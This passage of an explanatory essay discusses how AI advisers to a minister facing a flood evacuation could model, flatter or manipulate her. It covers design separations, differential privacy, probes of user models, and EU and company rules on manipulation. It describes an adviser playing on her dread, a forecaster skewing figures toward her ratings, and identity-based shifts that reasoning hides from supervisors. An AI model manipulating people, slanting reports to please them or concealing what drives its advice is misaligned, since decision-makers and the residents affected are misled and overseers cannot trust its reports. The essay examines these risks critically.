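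Checking the figure against the log would not stop the writer from giving the 35 per cent correctly and then spending three paragraphs on the last evacuation. The writer could also choose the forecast it prefers. If it may ask the forecaster to rerun its calculations under different assumptions, and the answers range from 20 to 50 per cent, it can report the 20 and the figure will match the log. The ministry therefore has to decide in advance which run's result appears first on the page.

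Training can also undo the separation. If developers train both systems on the minister's ratings, the forecaster will learn to skew its figures toward what she rates highly, even if it is never given her name. Developers should score the forecaster only on how closely its forecasts match what the river does.

The drawback for the decision-maker is that the forecaster doesn't understand her problem. It may predict the height of the flood at midnight when she needs to know whether the bridge will still be open at nine. Somebody has to relay her questions to it, and even a question can reveal something about her. For example, asking "Is it really above 20 per cent?" reveals the probability at which she would act.

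### Goals and profiles the minister controls

If the minister enters her goals in a form, the adviser does not need to infer them from her record, where it might also find the mockery and the dread. However, it will miss any goal that she forgets or prefers not to write down. How much else the adviser learns about her depends on the form's design. A choice from a menu of eight thresholds conveys at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers, whereas in a blank box she might write "I will not go through that again."

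A looser design lets the adviser keep plain-language notes on the decision-maker, which she can read, correct and delete. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam et al., 2026) gives some idea of what she would lose without such notes. Answers written using readable user summaries won 72 per cent of comparisons, against 28 per cent for GPT-4o's default answers. But these win rates measure preference, which flattery can also raise.

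A profile that a minister can read and edit may still describe her badly. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reports that editing a written profile moved a model's internal representation of the user in a consistent direction. But when 1,500 users were grouped by these representations, the groups followed the wording of the profiles and matched the genres people had reviewed no better than chance. A minister who changes "cautious" to "decisive" may therefore get different advice without making the system's representation of her any more accurate.

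### Crowds without individuals

Residents cannot correct an adviser's notes on them if they don't know the notes exist. A government can instead restrict the adviser to totals and averages for groups of people. The adviser can still forecast that 32,000 of a town's 40,000 residents will leave, and that half of those without a car will stay. It can no longer predict people who matter individually, such as a mayor who controls the buses. Totals and averages would also be useless for predicting whether a general might seize an island, because that depends on one person.

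Totals can also expose individuals by subtraction. If 31 people on a street would leave, and the count without the widow at number 9 is 30, then she would leave. Statisticians can prevent this by adding random noise to each count. Under the usual standard, differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a chosen setting. A single count meets this standard if its noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, and has an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the factor is 1.65 and the average error is two people. That error is trivial in a forecast of 32,000, but it hides whether the widow would leave. Each further count about the same people weakens the protection, so officials also have to limit how many counts they request.

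Even with aggregates alone, an adviser can still find the broadcast that most frightens the average resident.

### What a model can infer anyway

The main objection to these designs is that an adviser who isn't given a profile can still form one. If the minister is well known, a language model's training text may include the week of mocking headlines, and her own messages will give it more information about her.

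Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, tested how models respond to recognisable users. They presented Claude with 280 identities, half of them famous people, through details such as an email address and a short note on the user's job. Given a name and occupation, Claude could recall specific achievements of 61 to 71 per cent of the famous users. With prominent AI figures, it was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would, and with one Anthropic researcher it was 5 points less confident. Its reasoning mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1 per cent of the trials the researchers checked, so a supervisor who read the reasoning would almost always have missed this difference.

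These shifts are small, and the tasks did not include advising a politician. The largest effects involved AI safety researchers, so fame alone does not explain them. Still, if a system writes a new briefing for each reader and is told who the reader is, the briefings may differ. A ministry that wants everyone to get the same briefing should have the system write it once, without naming the reader, and send everyone the same file.

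The objection is strongest against a chatbot that talks to the minister every day but has no file on her. It has less force where the design limits what the adviser can receive or send, regardless of what it knows. For example, a forecaster can be a hydrological model that does not use language, and a menu of thresholds is uninformative about the minister even to a very capable system.

Telling a chatbot to ignore what it has inferred about a user does not reliably stop the inference from affecting its advice. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied how demographic hints in a conversation changed five models' recommendations. Removing a hint's internal signal often suppressed its influence better than instructing the model to disregard demographics. But removing one trait's influence without affecting the others worked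 only for some models and traits.

### Reading a model's estimate of its user

If developers cannot keep a model from forming an estimate of the minister, they may be able to show it to her. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a prototype for ordinary users. When a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues had models role-play thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then trained linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability:

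*p* = σ(*x* · *w*),

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

To change the estimate, the researchers replaced *x* with *x* + *Nv*, where *v* is a direction associated with, for example, a higher social class, and *N* sets the strength of the change. This altered the chatbot's answers, sometimes in troubling ways. It had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

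Their dashboard displayed the estimates beside the conversation and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Five people said that seeing these guesses was uncomfortable, but participants rated their wish to see them at 6.11 out of 7 on average. One man who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got eight days after he set his status to low. Some women received more detailed answers after they told the system that they were men. The participants were few and highly educated, but they found biases that the researchers had not anticipated.

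Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, disputes how much the probes' accuracy proves. He trained a simple classifier on the words of the same conversations, without the chatbot's activations, and it was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The role-played users were so explicit about themselves that a probe could score well by picking up their wording. Garg concludes that the accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal model of the user. The experiments that changed the activations are better evidence of such a model, because the chatbot's answers changed as a result.

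Later work reduces the dependence on invented users. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 58,000 texts, nearly half of them real conversations with chatbots. They asked each of three small models multiple-choice questions about the user, then trained a compressor to pack the answers into 128 numbers. They tested the compressor by giving these numbers to a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, and checking whether it gave the same answers. The method recovers the model's beliefs about a person, whether or not they are true. Probes trained on explicit statements of the kind a user might make about herself scored only about 0.4 out of 1 on these beliefs, while probes trained on the natural data scored about 0.7.

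The traits they studied are more relevant to a minister than age or class. They include the user's emotional state, her trust in AI and whether she wants the truth or confirmation. A minister could learn from such a display that her adviser thinks she wants to hear that she is right. But correcting one estimate could change others. In one model, pushing the estimate of a single trait in a chosen direction flipped 78 per cent of the answers about that trait and 37 per cent of the answers about other traits. If she lowered the system's estimate of her anxiety, its estimate of her politics might change too. Edits also altered how readily a model refused requests, so developers would have to control who can make edits.

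*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a decoder trained on a model's activations was better than direct questions at revealing what the model thinks of its user, though asking is easier. Holmov and colleagues add that stopping a model from voicing a belief about its user may not stop the belief from influencing its answers, and may make the belief harder to find.

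A list of traits would not show the minister where they came from. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror, which would let a user ask why an assistant keeps steering her a certain way. It would show her the inferred trait and the remarks that led to it, and let her limit the trait's influence. A minister could ask why her adviser keeps proposing partial evacuations, and find that it had given too much weight to one joke about the newspapers. The tool is only a proposal, and methods of this kind need access to a model's internal workings, which a ministry renting a commercial chatbot will not normally have.

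A display would also have to be kept secret, since a lobbyist would want to see it. Hiding it might not be enough. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an outsider could use an assistant's choices to reconstruct what it has retained about someone.

### Rules against manipulation

Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly tried to restrict manipulation rather than the modelling of people. The strictest rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

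An adviser that plays on the minister's dread to prevent an evacuation could well fall under this ban. The ban covers harm to other people, so the residents' drowning would count even though the minister was the one deceived. An adviser that slants a minor reform towards her tastes probably would not fall under it, because the harm is too slight or too hard to prove. Lawyers could also argue over whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if a system learned it from her ratings. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an adviser built only for the defence minister.

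The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to describing a policy adviser. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" (quoted in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment*, 2025). Such decision-makers include a minister deciding whether to evacuate a town. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that before releasing a model, companies that sign the code must work out how each such risk could arise, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable.

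The code is voluntary, as the research centre CSET notes, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding parts of the Act. Verdict reported that the EU's AI Office would start enforcing those parts one year after they took effect for new models (August 2026) and two years after for existing ones (August 2027). These duties fall on the company that makes the underlying model, but a ministry could create the danger after the company has finished its tests, by adding a memory of its minister to the model.

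Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, as a "critical capability level" that calls for extra precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the level exploratory and described tests on people. The tests compare a group without AI with groups that a model steers explicitly or non-explicitly. They measure whether manipulation works and how prone the model is to attempt it.

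The level remains in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, where it is listed under misuse. That heading fits a lobbyist who uses a model against a minister better than it fits an adviser model that has learned to please her, because nobody is misusing the adviser. The company is also the main judge of whether a model has reached the level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

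OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks. In the first version, the top threshold for persuasion was a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing, and thought that the need for a wider response from society did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. But the old threshold would probably not have caught an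 adviser that sways one minister's close decisions.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework again. The company said it was worried about its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of its Astra model, so persuasion may well stay out of the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

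The OpenAI rule most relevant to an adviser is now the Model Spec, the company's public guide to how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI concedes that its current ones do not yet fully reflect the new text. The Spec also requires models to understand what users intend and value instead of following instructions literally. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that a model should check with a person who might not endorse her own request on reflection. If the minister asked for reasons to leave the town where it is, an adviser following this guidance might ask whether she was thinking about the levee or the newspapers, but it would need to know something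 about her fears to ask that.
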